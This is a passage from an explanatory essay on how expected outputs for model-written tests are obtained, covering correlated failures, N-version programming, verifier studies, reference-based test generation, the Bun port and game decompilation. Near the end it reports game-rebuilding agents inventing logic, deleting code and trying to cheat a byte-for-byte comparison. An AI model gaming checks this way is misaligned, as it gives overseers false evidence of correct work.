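2. Four agents, each with a different role, review the drafts. One follows the wording of the description, one looks for edge cases, one checks general properties (a sorted list must contain the same items as the original), and one traces a likely algorithm. Another agent combines their conclusions.
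3. The model writes a candidate program from the description, and an interpreter runs the assertions against it.
4. The model rewrites each assertion that fails, using the description, the candidate program and the error message. Steps of running and rewriting continue for up to five rounds.

The table gives the percentage of correct expected outputs for GPT-4.1-mini.

| Benchmark | Direct answer | After the review | After running and rewriting |
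|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 80.2 | 91.7 | 93.7 |
| TestEval | 55.2 | 59.1 | 80.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 45.6 | 45.4 | 56.7 |
| ULT | 19.5 | 21.8 | 23.2 |

Most of the gain on HumanEval came from the review. On TestEval and LiveCodeBench, it came almost entirely from running code.

Nexus partly protects against copied errors. The agents discuss the expected outputs before they see the candidate program, and the finished tests will check a different program. The rewriting prompt also repeats the task description. But no step corrects the candidate program. If it contains `total > 50`, a correct assertion that a total of 50 gives 0 will fail, and Nexus can change only the assertion.

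Huang and colleagues describe the results of running this program as evidence "independent of the original documentation", but the model writes the program from that documentation. The gains show that the rewriting corrects more expected outputs than it breaks. It probably breaks some, since accuracy on HumanEval fell from 93.3% after one round to 93.1% after three.

### How DuET combines code and pseudocode

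An earlier method, TestChain, generates a program from the description, runs it on the test input and uses the result as the expected output. *DUET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds a second way to get the expected output. The model separately writes pseudocode, an informal outline of the algorithm, and works through it on the input without running any code. DUET collects ten answers each way and takes a vote, giving extra weight to either set of ten if all its answers agree.

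On 442 LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-4 Turbo predicted 74.2% of the outputs correctly by voting over direct answers. TestChain with voting reached 75.5%, and DuET 81.1%. Han and colleagues also divided a smaller set of 76 problems by whether the generated code was correct:

| Method | Correct outputs when the code was correct (%) | Correct outputs when the code was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the code | 100 | 39.4 |
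| Work through pseudocode | 86.7 | 53.9 |
| DuET | 97.3 | 51.1 |

Code counts as wrong here if it fails on any of a problem's inputs, so running wrong code can still give the right output on other inputs. DuET loses a little accuracy when the code is correct and gains almost 12 points when the code is wrong.

The source of a test's expected outputs also affects program selection. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 20 programs for each of 554 easy LiveCodeBench problems, and five generated tests determined which one to use. The chosen program was correct 54.2% of the time when the model predicted the expected outputs directly, 48.6% when they came from running generated code, and 57.4% with DuET. Han and colleagues suggest that outputs taken from the candidate programs add little when most candidates are right and mislead the selection when most are wrong.

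Pseudocode helps with errors the model makes when turning a plan into code. If the model wrote `>` by mistake in `delivery_fee`, its pseudocode may still contain the correct condition, "50 or more". Pseudocode helps little if the model misread the shop's rule, because the code and the pseudocode are likely to share that error.

### When current behaviour is the right standard

Once people have good reason to trust a program, they can reasonably use its current output as the expected output in tests. Suppose a developer corrects `delivery_fee`, checks it against the shop's rules and writes a test recording that a total of 50 gives 0. If a later rewrite brings back the `>`, that test will fail. This is regression testing, which compares a program's new behaviour with its old behaviour.

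Editing failing tests makes sense in this setting too, because a new test that fails on a trusted program is probably wrong. *Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information* states this assumption. MockMill treats failures as problems with the tests by default, and users can inspect the failures if they suspect a bug in the code.

Models can write assertions well for code that is assumed to be correct. In a 2024 study, Konstantinou and colleagues had four models write assertions for such code and kept only those that passed. In 11 of 12 comparisons, these assertions caught slightly more of the faults later planted in the code than EvoSuite's did.

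A pull request often involves both trusted and untrusted code. The functions it doesn't change may have been in use for years, so it is reasonable to record their outputs as expected values in tests. Nobody has yet relied on the lines it changes. For tests of those lines, Charoosaei and colleagues advise reviewers to check the expected values against the specification or the pull request's description. They also advise tool builders to report a failing test as a possible fault in the code instead of repairing or discarding the test.

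## Whether a second reader or a second model makes different mistakes

A test writer who never sees the code can't copy an error from it, but may still make the same error independently. Engineers had this problem decades before language models, when they tried to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, an idea from 1978, separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification. The system runs every version on each input and uses the output that most of them return. This was expensive because three versions cost roughly three times as much as one. Now that language models write programs cheaply, people have begun experimenting with many versions again, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

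The method assumes that versions fail independently, meaning that two versions fail on the same input no more often than chance predicts. If each of two versions fails on one input in a thousand, independence implies that both fail on one in a million. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

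In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to remove ambiguities found in an earlier experiment, and they told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, used as the reference.

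The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would imply about 127 such inputs, so joint failures were about ten times as common as expected. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

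About half of the faults occurred in more than one version. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a weak grasp of geometry and thought none of the shared faults came from the specification. So separate programmers can make the same mistakes even when the specification is clear.

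N-version programming can still be useful despite this result. Knight and Leveson examined every possible group of three versions, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that voting made these groups about ten times as reliable as single versions on average. Some groups were still considerably less reliable than some single versions.

### Why separate authors fail on the same inputs

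Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that joint failures need no contact between the authors. Let *d* be the difficulty of an input, meaning the share of all programmers who might have taken the job whose program would fail on it. If we pick two of these programmers independently, both of their programs fail on that input with probability *d*². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

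E[*d*²] = (E[*d*])² + Var(*d*)

Here E[*d*] is the average difficulty and Var(*d*) is its variance. If failures were independent, only the first term would appear. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Suppose *d*, the probability that a program fails on a given input, is 0.5 on a tenth of the inputs and 0 on the rest. Each program then fails on 5% of inputs on average. Two programs can fail together only on the difficult tenth, where each fails half the time, so the joint failure rate is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%. If their failures were independent across all inputs, the rate would be 0.25%. The difference of 2.25 percentage points is the variance of *d*. Seeing one program fail tells us that the input is difficult, which raises the chance that the other also fails from 5% to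 50%.

When some inputs are harder than others for every version, redundancy can be much less effective than it looks. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single version fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. If versions failed independently, five would be enough to bring the majority vote's failure rate below one in a billion. With the spread of difficulty they assumed, it takes seventeen.

Adding versions to a vote can also make a wrong majority more likely. This happens on any input where *d* is above 0.5, because most programmers get the answer wrong. The same threshold applies to shared misreadings in CodeT.

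### Changing the second author's method

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both authors come from the same population, so the same inputs are difficult for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two authors use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulties, *d*_A and *d*_B, and the chance of a joint failure becomes

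E[*d*_A] × E[*d*_B] + Cov(*d*_A, *d*_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are difficult for one author tend to be difficult for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy. In the example above, the first author fails half the time on a tenth of the inputs. The second author also fails on 5% of inputs overall, but the failures may fall in different places:

| Where the second author fails | Joint failures (%) |
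|---|---|
| Half the time on the same tenth | 2.5 |
| Half the time on a tenth that half overlaps with the first | 1.25 |
| 5% of the time on every input | 0.25 |
| Half the time on a completely different tenth | 0 |

The last row is better than independence. Littlewood and Miller proved that this is possible in theory, but Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify expecting it in a real project.

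All four rows assume that the second author is as good as the first. Suppose instead that the second author fails on 60% of the inputs in the difficult tenth and 70% of all the others. The two authors find different inputs difficult, and the covariance is negative, but they fail together on 3% of inputs. That is more than if the second author were just like the first, so a different author helps only if the benefit of making different mistakes outweighs any loss of skill.

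### From two programs to a program and its test

The reasoning about second versions of a program also applies to finding faults with a test suite. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) replaced the difficulty of an input with the difficulty of a fault, which is the chance that a given testing method misses it. Using the same method twice finds fewer faults than independence would predict, because the faults missed the first time are probably hard for that method to find. Two different methods can find more faults than independence would predict if each is good at finding the faults the other tends to miss.

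Misreadings need a further step, which is an analogy and not a result from these papers. Let *d* be the chance that a model misreads a particular clause of a task description, and suppose again that it is 0.5 for a tenth of the clauses and 0 for the others. How often the program and its test both misread a clause then depends on who writes the test:

| Test writer | Both misread the clause (%) |
|---|---|
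| Same model, same conversation, keeping its first reading | 5 |
| Same model, fresh conversation | 2.5 |
| Different model, equally good, with unrelated difficulties | 0.25 |

In this picture, a fresh conversation gives the model a second chance to read a clause correctly, but only a different model can change which clauses are difficult.

The percentages overstate false agreement, because two readers can misread a clause in different ways, and then the test may fail. But when a clause has only two plausible readings, as with "second-largest", two readers who both misread it make the same mistake. Nobody seems to have measured *d* for the clauses of real task descriptions, so the table compares the arrangements under only one assumption, and real models could differ much less.

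Some gaps in knowledge differ between models. Zietsman (2026) planted a bug that broke a professional convention in each of five short functions, then had four models review the code five times each without telling them the conventions. One function swapped the reserve fuel times for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini found the error in all five runs, while Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Amazon Q never did. Claude described the swapped values as the official rule.

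Another function broke a medical coding rule about which codes can be a patient's main diagnosis, and all four models missed the bug every time. When no model has learned a rule, *d* is 1 for every model, and switching models doesn't help catch the bug. The experiment is tiny, its bugs were chosen to make this point, and two of the four models come from the same family, so it illustrates the theory but doesn't show how common either case is.

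### What twelve models got wrong together

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with language models on a larger scale. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages, in response to three kinds of prompt: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model made five attempts at each combination, which gave 900 programs per problem.

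The researchers chose problems of medium difficulty, because a problem that nearly all programs get right or nearly all get wrong reveals little about shared failures. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and an average of 20.6 edge-case tests, such as inputs of the largest allowed size. The expected outputs came from human-written solutions.

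To compare two programs, Nogueira and colleagues counted the tests that both failed. If one program fails *F*₁ of *T* tests and the other fails *F*₂, independence predicts *F*₁*F*₂/*T* joint failures. Their score is the difference between the actual and predicted numbers, divided by the standard deviation of that number under independence:

*Z* = (joint failures − *F*₁*F*₂/*T*) / √(*F*₁*F*₂(*T* − *F*₁)(*T* − *F*₂) / (*T*²(*T* − 1)))

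For example, if two programs each fail three of ten tests and their failures are independent, the expected number of joint failures is 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If they fail the same three tests, *Z* = (3 − 0.9)/0.7 = 3.

The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. About 66% of the pairs failed together significantly more often than independence predicts on ordinary tests, and about 72% did on edge cases. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures are more strongly correlated on edge cases, but the scores exaggerate the difference. The highest possible score, which two programs get when their failures are identical, is √(*T* − 1), where *T* is the number of tests. That maximum is 3 for the ten ordinary tests and about 4.4 for the average of 20.6 edge-case tests. The average scores are roughly 68% and 77% of those maximums, so much of the rise may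 come from having more edge-case tests.

The score also treats all tests in a category as equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee showed that uneven difficulty is enough to make independently written programs fail together, so a positive score doesn't mean that the models learned the same mistake from the same training data. Whatever their cause, shared failures make two programs less useful as checks on each other.

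To measure the practical effect, the researchers had groups of three or five programs vote. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. The table shows how much of the gain expected under independent failures each kind of group achieved.

| Programs in the group | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
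| At least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| At least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| At least two kinds of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helped most, and asking for an unconventional solution made little difference. The choice of models also mattered. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. But no mixture was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone, which had a reliability of 0.98. The best mixture, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97.

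Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most shared an underlying fault. The task depended on where values lay on a grid, and these programs used only overall quantities such as the grid's size. Programs can therefore share a mistake but fail on different tests, and the score does not detect the shared mistake.

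Other shared faults matter less for tests. In another problem, many programs used a long loop where a short calculation would do, and timed out on large inputs. A model that writes an expected output can't make that mistake in the test, and an implicit oracle catches the timeout. So joint failures between two programs are an imperfect guide to how often a program and a test will share an error. The contest problems also had precise descriptions with one correct behaviour, so the study provides little evidence about ambiguous clauses. It excluded the strongest models of the time because of their cost.

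### What disagreement shows

In differential testing, a tester runs two or more programs on the same inputs and looks for differences in their outputs. If a task allows only one correct output and two programs return different ones, at least one program is wrong, even if their failures are strongly correlated. But the stronger that correlation, the weaker the evidence that an output is correct when the programs agree on it.

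In the earlier example, where a tenth of the inputs are difficult, two programs both succeed on 92.5% of inputs, both fail on 2.5%, and split on 5%. If they always return the same wrong output when both fail, they agree on 95% of inputs, and 2.6% of the agreed outputs are wrong. Someone who assumed the failures were independent would estimate under 0.3%. A disagreement means at least one program is wrong, whether or not the failures are independent.

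Knight and Leveson noted that people often recommended writing two versions so that each could serve as a pseudo-oracle for the other. Two earlier experiments had accepted every output on which the versions agreed, so they could not have detected an error both versions shared.

Some engineers instead built systems that fell back to a safe state when two programs disagreed, so the systems didn't have to determine which program was right. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much for too long. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways ran two programs for its signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed.

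A failing model-written test is a disagreement too, but a code-and-test pipeline has no safe fallback equivalent to a red signal. Some disagreements are harmless, since two correct programs can round a number differently. Knight and Leveson gave all their programmers the same comparison function to prevent such disagreements. Nogueira and colleagues left out six problems because those problems allowed several correct outputs.

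### A verifier in a fresh context

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) studied separate test writers directly. They used three small web-style services: one for documents and payments, one for booking rooms and one for lending equipment. Each service had ten written requirements. Sion and April wrote the first service themselves, and two models that took no other part in the experiment wrote the others.

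For each service, the builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote a program and its own tests from the specification and a few visible tests, then revised them for up to five rounds. A verifier then wrote further tests without seeing the builder's conversation or tests. In some conditions it saw only the specification and the name of the class to test. In others it also saw the program and slightly altered copies of the program that its tests had failed to catch. The verifier was either Claude Sonnet 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

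Sion and April measured the tests on 46 planted faults that the visible tests did not catch, each a small change to a reference solution. They ran the whole procedure five times per service.

| Test writer | Planted faults detected (%) | Invalid tests (%) | Extra tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 85.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Fresh Claude, specification only | 90.6 | 1.9 | 67,400 |
| Fresh Claude, specification and program | 93.7 | 1.0 | 76,400 |
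| Fresh Claude, specification first, then program | 95.4 | 0.7 | 125,900 |
| GPT-5.5, specification first, then program | 85.1 | 2.3 | 69,800 |

Sion and April preregistered two comparisons. In the first, the fresh two-stage Claude verifier detected 11 faults more often than the builder did, one less often, and 34 equally often. In the second, it detected 13 faults more often than GPT-5.5 did, none less often, and 33 equally often.

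The builder and the fresh verifier differed mostly on faults in behaviour that the builder had programmed correctly but not tested. In the payments service, a client can attach a key to a request so that sending it twice doesn't charge the user twice. The key has to belong to the user, so that it still works after the user logs in again. Two planted faults tied this key, or a similar marker for paging through results, to the login session. The builder's tests caught neither fault in ten chances, and the fresh verifier's tests caught them six times.

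The gain was uneven. On the equipment service, all the Claude conditions detected the same 14 of 15 faults every time.

### A defect in the harness

The invalid-test rates in the table don't count failures caused by a mistake in the harness, the code that ran the tests. Sion and April found the mistake after the runs. The harness called every test function without arguments, but many of the verifiers' tests needed them because they ran the same check on several sets of values. Those tests crashed on every program, including the reference solution, and accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests first counted as invalid. With them included, 7% to 11% of each verifier's tests looked invalid. When Sion and April reran the tests properly, the two comparisons came out at 11 to 0 and 10 to 0, so the main results held.

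In one run, the builder correctly replied that the tests failed because nothing had passed them their arguments, and it left its program unchanged. An interpreter's report is reliable only if the code that calls the interpreter works, and in this run a correct program failed valid tests.

Even a low rate of invalid tests can block many correct programs if a team releases only programs that pass every test. With the harness defect corrected, the two-stage Claude verifier's tests would have blocked 8 of the 15 final programs, all of which were correct, although only 0.7% of its tests were invalid.

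GPT-5.5's tests would have blocked none of the 15, even though 2.3% of those tests failed on the reference solution. The builder's final programs must therefore have passed them. Either the two models filled a gap in the specification the same way, or the builder changed its program to satisfy the tests. The published rates don't show which happened.

### What the verifier study left untested

All of the builder's final programs passed every hidden test, so there was no detectable misreading for a verifier to share or avoid. The planted faults measured how much of the required behaviour the tests covered, not whether a second reader would have understood a confusing clause differently. Sion and April say this and leave the question to tasks on which the builder fails.

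The advantage of a fresh context is also hard to separate from the effect of extra work. The two-stage verifier used about 126,000 tokens beyond the builder's own work, and it received examples of faults that its tests had missed. The builder might have found more faults with the same budget and hints. Better evidence for a fresh context comes from experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues on faulty programs, in which models found more faults when they wrote tests without having seen the code.

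In Sion and April's study, the verifier given the program as well as the specification detected slightly more faults than the one given only the specification. But these programs were correct, so they contained no mistakes for the verifier to copy.

### Diversity against skill

The two 2026 studies got different results from bringing in a different model, but the results are compatible under Littlewood and Miller's formula. Nogueira and colleagues found that mixing models improved voting, while Sion and April found that replacing Claude with GPT-5.5 made the tests worse. Nogueira and colleagues report the share of the possible gain, which largely adjusts for how good each program is and so reflects the covariance. Sion and April counted detected faults, which also depends on the tester's average skill. They compared only one pair of models, so they could not separate the effect of a different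 provider from the effect of a weaker tester. GPT-5.5 also used little more than half as many tokens as Claude in the same role, so it may have done less work.

In absolute terms, no mixture of models beat GPT-OSS alone in either study. A developer who replaces a strong test-writing model with a weaker one from another company may lose more from the drop in ability than they gain from the difference between models.

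Adding a second test writer is safer than replacing the first. An extra test can't stop another test from catching a fault, whereas in a vote, weak programs can outvote a strong one. But a second writer also adds invalid tests, and each of those can send a correct program back for repair. Sion and April did not test the two models' suites together, and their data showed little sign that GPT-5.5 would have added much.

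There is less evidence about misreadings, because Nogueira and colleagues used clear descriptions and Sion and April's builder did not misread its specifications. To measure the effect properly, researchers would need to use descriptions that models do misread, then count how often the same misreading appears in tests written by a fresh copy of the same model and in tests written by a different, equally capable model.

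Sion and April deliberately left five points open in the payments specification, including whether a client could send an empty key with a payment. The results on this point hint that a second reader can notice a gap the builder misses. Claude raised the question in three of five runs when it worked from the specification alone, and in all five when it later saw the program as well. The builder, the verifier that saw the program from the start, and GPT-5.5 never raised it. None of these models could know the answer, but a verifier that reports an open question gives the task's author a chance to settle it before the same guess ends up in both the program and the tests.

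## When a trusted program supplies the expected outputs

A model writing tests can misread the task even in a fresh conversation, and so can a model from another company. If the model chooses only the test inputs, a program that already performs the task correctly can compute the expected outputs. The program doesn't use the task description, so the model's misreading of it can't make those outputs wrong.

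### Inputs from the model, outputs from the reference

The procedure has three steps:

1. The model reads the task description and writes test inputs, or a script that generates them.
2. An interpreter runs the reference solution on each input and records the result as the expected output.
3. The interpreter runs the candidate program on the same inputs and compares the results.

For example, a model that misreads `sort_array` may propose the input `[2, 4, 3, 0, 1, 5, 6]` and give the list in ascending order as the expected output. The reference program returns descending order, so a candidate program with the same misreading fails. TestChain lacks this protection because the model writes the program that computes the outputs.

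The model can still choose bad inputs. `second_largest([5])` has no right answer, because the list needs at least two entries. One trusted program might return 5 and another might crash. If the test expects 5, a correct program that raises an error will fail, so the test is invalid even though a trusted program computed the expected output.

The model can also miss inputs that matter, for example by testing `sort_array` only on lists of one or two entries. A misreading makes this more likely, because a model that has missed the other reading won't deliberately test a list for which the two readings give different outputs.

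Two widely used sources of tests, EvalPlus and LiveCodeBench, get their expected outputs from trusted programs. EvalPlus, the project behind HumanEval+, alters existing inputs and runs a reference solution on them. HumanEval originally had an average of 7.7 tests per problem. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* that pass rates fell by 15% with 80 times as many tests. LiveCodeBench combines generated inputs with outputs from trusted solutions to contest problems.

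### Tests for 1,840 contest problems

To measure how good such tests are, Ma and colleagues collected 1,840 recent problems from the contest sites AtCoder, Codeforces and Nowcoder. They also collected human submissions that the sites had rejected as wrong or too slow, averaging about 37 per problem. The detection rate is the average share of a problem's rejected submissions that its test suite catches. Suite accuracy, which they call verifier accuracy, is the share of problems for which the suite catches all the rejected submissions.

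When open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3 wrote 50 complete tests per problem, the detection rate was often below 60%, and fewer than 10% of suites caught every known wrong submission. Many of the tests had expected outputs that differed from the reference solution's. The models' own programs did much better on these tests than on AtCoder's official ones.

Results on the AtCoder problems alone were slightly better. The last column shows the results after the researchers added simple hints from human solutions, such as boundary values.

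| Source of expected outputs | Suite accuracy, 50 tests (%) | With simple human hints (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 11.30 | 15.06 |
| Reference solution | 23.36 | 27.95 |

Using a reference roughly doubled suite accuracy, but the inputs also differed, since the model chose them individually in the first row and they were random in the second. The researchers also checked the model-written tests against the reference and seem to have scored only the valid ones. If so, the first row mostly reflects a shortage of usable tests. A pipeline with no reference would keep the invalid tests too, so its real disadvantage could be larger.

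Even with correct outputs, more than three-quarters of the suites missed at least one wrong submission. Suite accuracy is a strict measure, because a suite fails if it misses just one wrong submission out of 37. In another comparison, suites of 100 random inputs caught 82.85% of wrong submissions, but only 21.89% of the suites caught them all. If each of 37 submissions had an independent 82.85% chance of being caught, about 0.1% of suites would catch them all. The misses are therefore probably concentrated in particular problems, although some problems may also have far fewer wrong submissions than average.

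LiveCodeBench's tests have the same weakness. The researchers took model-written programs that had passed these tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a site with its own private tests. LeetCode's tests found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

### Why more inputs stop helping

Let *p* be the chance that one test exposes the fault in a wrong program, which was 1 − *b* in the earlier formula for a run of passes. If tests were independent, at least one of *n* tests would expose the fault with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches 100% as *n* grows. But tests from one generator tend to expose or miss a fault together, so Ma and colleagues add a correlation *r* between any two of them.

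Let *X* be the number of tests that expose the fault. Its variance is the sum of *n* individual variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances:

Var(*X*) = *np*(1 − *p*) + *n*(*n* − 1)*rp*(1 − *p*) = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Independent tests would give only *np*(1 − *p*), so correlation multiplies the variance by the factor in square brackets. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household, who tend to give similar answers. They divide the sample size by this factor to get an effective sample size, which here is the effective number of tests:

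*n*_eff = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*r*. Using *n*_eff in place of *n* in the formula for independent tests gives the limit

1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*r*)

With *p* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.1, an unlimited number of tests is equivalent to only ten independent ones, so the limit is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

| Tests | Effective number | Detection, *r* = 0.1 (%) | Detection if independent (%) |
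|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 69.1 | 89.3 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 84.9 | 99.999 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 87.1 | nearly 100 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 89.0 | nearly 100 |
| Limit | 10 | 89.3 | 100 |

Detection rates in the experiments levelled off in much the same way. But the formula is an approximation, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, because matching the variance doesn't fix the chance that every test misses. Two invented cases show how much this can matter. Both have *p* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.1:

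- Two-sevenths of wrong programs pass every test the generator can produce, and each of the others fails 28% of tests. Detection can't rise above 71%.
- Half of the wrong programs fail about 33% of tests, and the other half fail about 7%. Detection approaches 100%, and 50 tests already reach about 99%.

The true limit is the share of wrong programs that the generator's inputs can expose at all. The correlation arises because some faults are harder to expose than others, just as uneven difficulty made separately written programs fail together in Eckhardt and Lee's analysis. So *p* and *r* are a reasonable guide to diminishing returns, but they can't give the exact limit.

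### Missed inputs and wrong outputs

A shared misreading also limited what more tests could achieve, but that limit has a different cause and needs a different remedy.

If a suite for `sort_array` contains only short lists, adding the seven-entry list exposes the misreading, because the trusted program supplies the right output. If the model also writes the expected outputs, adding that list may not help, because the model may expect the wrong order. Wrong expected outputs can also make a correct program fail, which missing inputs never do.

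The two percentages aren't directly comparable either. The 89% is the share of wrong programs that the tests catch, while the earlier 93% was the share of passing programs that are correct. If 70% of all programs are correct, as in the earlier example, and the tests catch 89% of the wrong ones, about 96% of the passing programs are correct.

### What human solutions and bugs add

Choosing better inputs requires some idea of where programs go wrong, and models may capture only a narrow range of errors. Ma and colleagues plotted the error patterns of faulty programs in two dimensions and found that the models' errors formed tight clusters, while human errors were widely spread. Tests built mainly from model-generated data also missed human bugs more often than model bugs.

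The clustering fits the evidence that different models' programs often fail together, though a plot can't show how strongly the errors are correlated. It also means that many faulty model-written programs can pass a suite that misses the inputs behind one cluster.

SAGA, the method the researchers propose, gives a model two kinds of human work. The model searches ten correct solutions to each problem for boundary values and special cases. It also compares pairs of programs from the same person, a rejected submission and the corrected version, to find inputs on which they differ. The model then writes scripts that generate inputs, along with code that checks whether the inputs obey the problem's limits. The reference program computes the expected output for each input.

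The table shows results for 270 newer problems, with DeepSeek-V3 and 50 tests per problem.

| Method | Wrong submissions caught (%) | Suite accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TestChain | 68.31 | 11.88 |
| EvalPlus | 71.12 | 15.15 |
| Random inputs, as in LiveCodeBench | 81.07 | 16.72 |
| SAGA, correct solutions only | 88.00 | 26.05 |
| SAGA, corrected bugs only | 88.16 | 26.67 |
| SAGA, both | 90.62 | 32.58 |

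Human-written correct solutions and human bugs seem to contribute different information. In a separate experiment on Codeforces problems, suite accuracy fell from 47.08% to 38.73% when the researchers left out the bugs and doubled the number of correct solutions.

The benefit of learning from buggy submissions may be partly overstated, because the submissions SAGA learns from and the ones used to score it seem to come from the same pool. The version that saw only correct solutions doesn't have this problem, and it still did much better than random inputs. Even the full method let at least one wrong submission through on two-thirds of the problems.

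Mixing inputs from two models also helped. On Codeforces, suite accuracy averaged over suites of up to 50 tests was 20.1% for random inputs from DeepSeek-V3, 16.9% for those from Qwen2.5-72B and 26.3% for a mixture. Using a second model this way is safer than having it write complete tests because it can't introduce wrong expected outputs, though it may still propose illegal inputs.

### Checking a port against the original

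A developer who already has a correct program rarely needs another one. The main exception is a port, which reproduces an existing program in a different language.

In 2026, Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude models to port Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that one engineer supervised about 64 copies of Claude at a time, and that they translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. Other copies of Claude reviewed every change and looked for differences from the Zig code.

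Bun's test suite was written in TypeScript, so it could test both the original and the port. It contained over a million assertions, and their expected outputs came from years of earlier development, not from the models doing the port. The team didn't skip or delete any tests, and all of them passed on every platform before the merge.

The port still introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed. In one case, the Zig code did necessary work inside an `assert`, which runs in every build, but the Rust version used `debug_assert!`, which disappears from release builds along with everything inside it. As a result, a feature that reloads web pages during development broke for some projects, but only in release builds.

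Another regression involved an off-by-one error in the original Zig code that mattered only with an enormous number of long filenames. The port copied the error and lowered the limit on stored filenames from about 8.4 million to 270,272, so real projects ran into it.

Bun's tests had recorded their expected outputs in advance. A tester can also run the old and new versions side by side, so that the old version supplies the expected output for any input an agent tries. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Lingamneni, 2026) did this for three programs that a model had translated from COBOL, an old business language, to Java. When the agent got stuck, another component identified the condition that kept it from reaching the rest of the program. The tests reached nearly every branch of two open-source programs and 91.90% of the branches in a company's internal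 one. The Java version matched the COBOL in every accepted test, but the branches that the tests didn't reach remained unchecked.

### Rebuilding games byte for byte

Hobbyists who reconstruct the source code of old video games can use a stricter check. In a matching decompilation, the new source code has to produce the same bytes as the original game when compiled with the original compiler and settings. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) attributes much of AI agents' recent success at decompiling games to this check, which they can run repeatedly for hours without a person grading the work.

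A byte-for-byte match removes the problem of missed inputs, because identical programs behave identically on every input. In the terms of Barr and colleagues, the check is sound if the goal is to reproduce the original, but it isn't complete, because it rejects code that does the same thing as the original but compiles to different bytes.

Maurice Heumann's reconstruction of a 2009 shooter shows what can happen without such a check. In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They reconstructed about 80% of the game, which started, displayed its menu and loaded maps. But Heumann (2026) writes in *500+ Billion Tokens Later* that the code was "semantically wrong". The agents had invented some logic and removed other parts they considered unnecessary.

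The reviewer had access to the original game, but nobody had defined what counted as correct. Heumann also wanted to modernise the code, so some differences were acceptable. When an agent left a comment justifying a change, the reviewer tended to accept the explanation without checking the original.

Heumann then added an automatic comparison with the original. The agents first tried to cheat it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild*, but by October 2026, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched byte for byte. Some of the functions that don't match may still behave correctly, but the byte comparison can't show which.

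Many projects use weaker checks. Confirming that a game starts, for example, applies only an implicit oracle. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down Because AI Has Made It Too Easy* that the administrator of decomp.dev, a game decompilation site that announced its closure in October 2026, complained of people rushing out "half-baked" ports that barely worked.

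### When the reference is wrong

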